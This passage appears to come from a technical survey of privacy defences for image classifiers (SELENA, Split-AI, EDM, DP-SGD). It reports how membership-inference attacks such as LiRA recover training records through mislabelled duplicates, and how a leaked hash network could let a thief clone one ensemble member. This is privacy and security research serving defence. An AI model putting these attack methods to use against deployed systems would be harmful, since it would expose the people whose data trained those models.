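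In an existing attack called LiRA, the attacker trains many models with and without the record in question and checks which group the target model resembles. Against SELENA on CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 6.8% of ordinary training records and 13.8% of mislabelled ones. When half of the mislabelled records also had a duplicate in the training data, as would happen if the operator included each duplicate with probability 1/2, it identified 52.7%.

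The five-member example shows why duplicates matter. Suppose A is a cat mislabelled as a dog, and B is an almost identical picture with the right label. Split-AI uses members 2 and 3 to classify B because neither trained on it, but both trained on A, so they probably classify B as a dog. The second model is trained on this prediction for B and makes a similar one for A. If A had not been in the data, members 2 and 3 would probably have classified B as a cat. An attacker can therefore use the second model to infer whether A was in the data, even though Split-AI never used a member to classify a record it had trained on.

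In the main test, each duplicate was in the training data only half the time, which kept the success rate close to 50%. When the duplicates were always present and also mislabelled, LiRA identified 99.7% of the records. Aerni and colleagues call this second setting not entirely realistic because they found no such pairs in CIFAR-10.

Tang and colleagues noticed that similar records with different labels could leak, but argued that such records were rare. Only six of 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures had a differently labelled test picture within the smallest distance they checked. But Aerni and colleagues found natural examples in CIFAR-10, such as a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". The rarity of these records lowers the average leak but does not protect the people whose records are among them.

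The next table compares SELENA with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. DP-SGD can provide a mathematical privacy guarantee, but the noise used here was too weak to give a meaningful one. The last two columns show the percentage of training records identified.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Test accuracy | Ordinary records | Most vulnerable records |
|---|---|---|---|
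| None | 94.10 | 13.4 | 100.0 |
| SELENA | 92.88 | 6.8 | 52.7 |
| DP-SGD | 91.12 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.79 | 4.8 | 63.2 |

DP-SGD reduces the worst leak from 52.7% to 9.5% but lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. Aerni and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they studied can compete with well-tuned DP-SGD, although in the last row SELENA does better when DP-SGD is adjusted towards similar accuracy. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) still cites their result in favour of differential privacy.

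More generally, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that distillation alone gives only limited privacy. Their attacks could succeed without querying any training record, by using other inputs whose predictions the training data strongly influenced.

### What each selector has to hide

EDM must keep its hash network secret to hide which member answers each query. Kariyappa and colleagues argue that even if the secret got out, averaging would still take a thief several queries per picture. But a thief with the hash network could run it on a large collection of pictures and send only those that go to the first member. All the labels would then come from one model, without extra queries. The thief would need about five times as many pictures to choose from, which is a small obstacle when unlabelled pictures are plentiful. The clone might still be poor,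 because that member was trained to give unusual answers on unfamiliar pictures. The researchers did not test this attack.

Split-AI has to hide whether a query matches a training record, but an attacker who knows only the general selection rule can find out by altering or repeating the query. The selector also needs the training data to look for matches, so anyone who stole the complete system would have the records too. SELENA avoids both problems by using the selector only during training.

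An attacker who knows SELENA's rule therefore still has no selector to manipulate. The LiRA tests assumed an attacker who could train complete SELENA models and knew nearly all of the data. The attacks succeeded because one record influences the labels of similar records, and this influence would remain even if the operator kept every detail of the selection secret.
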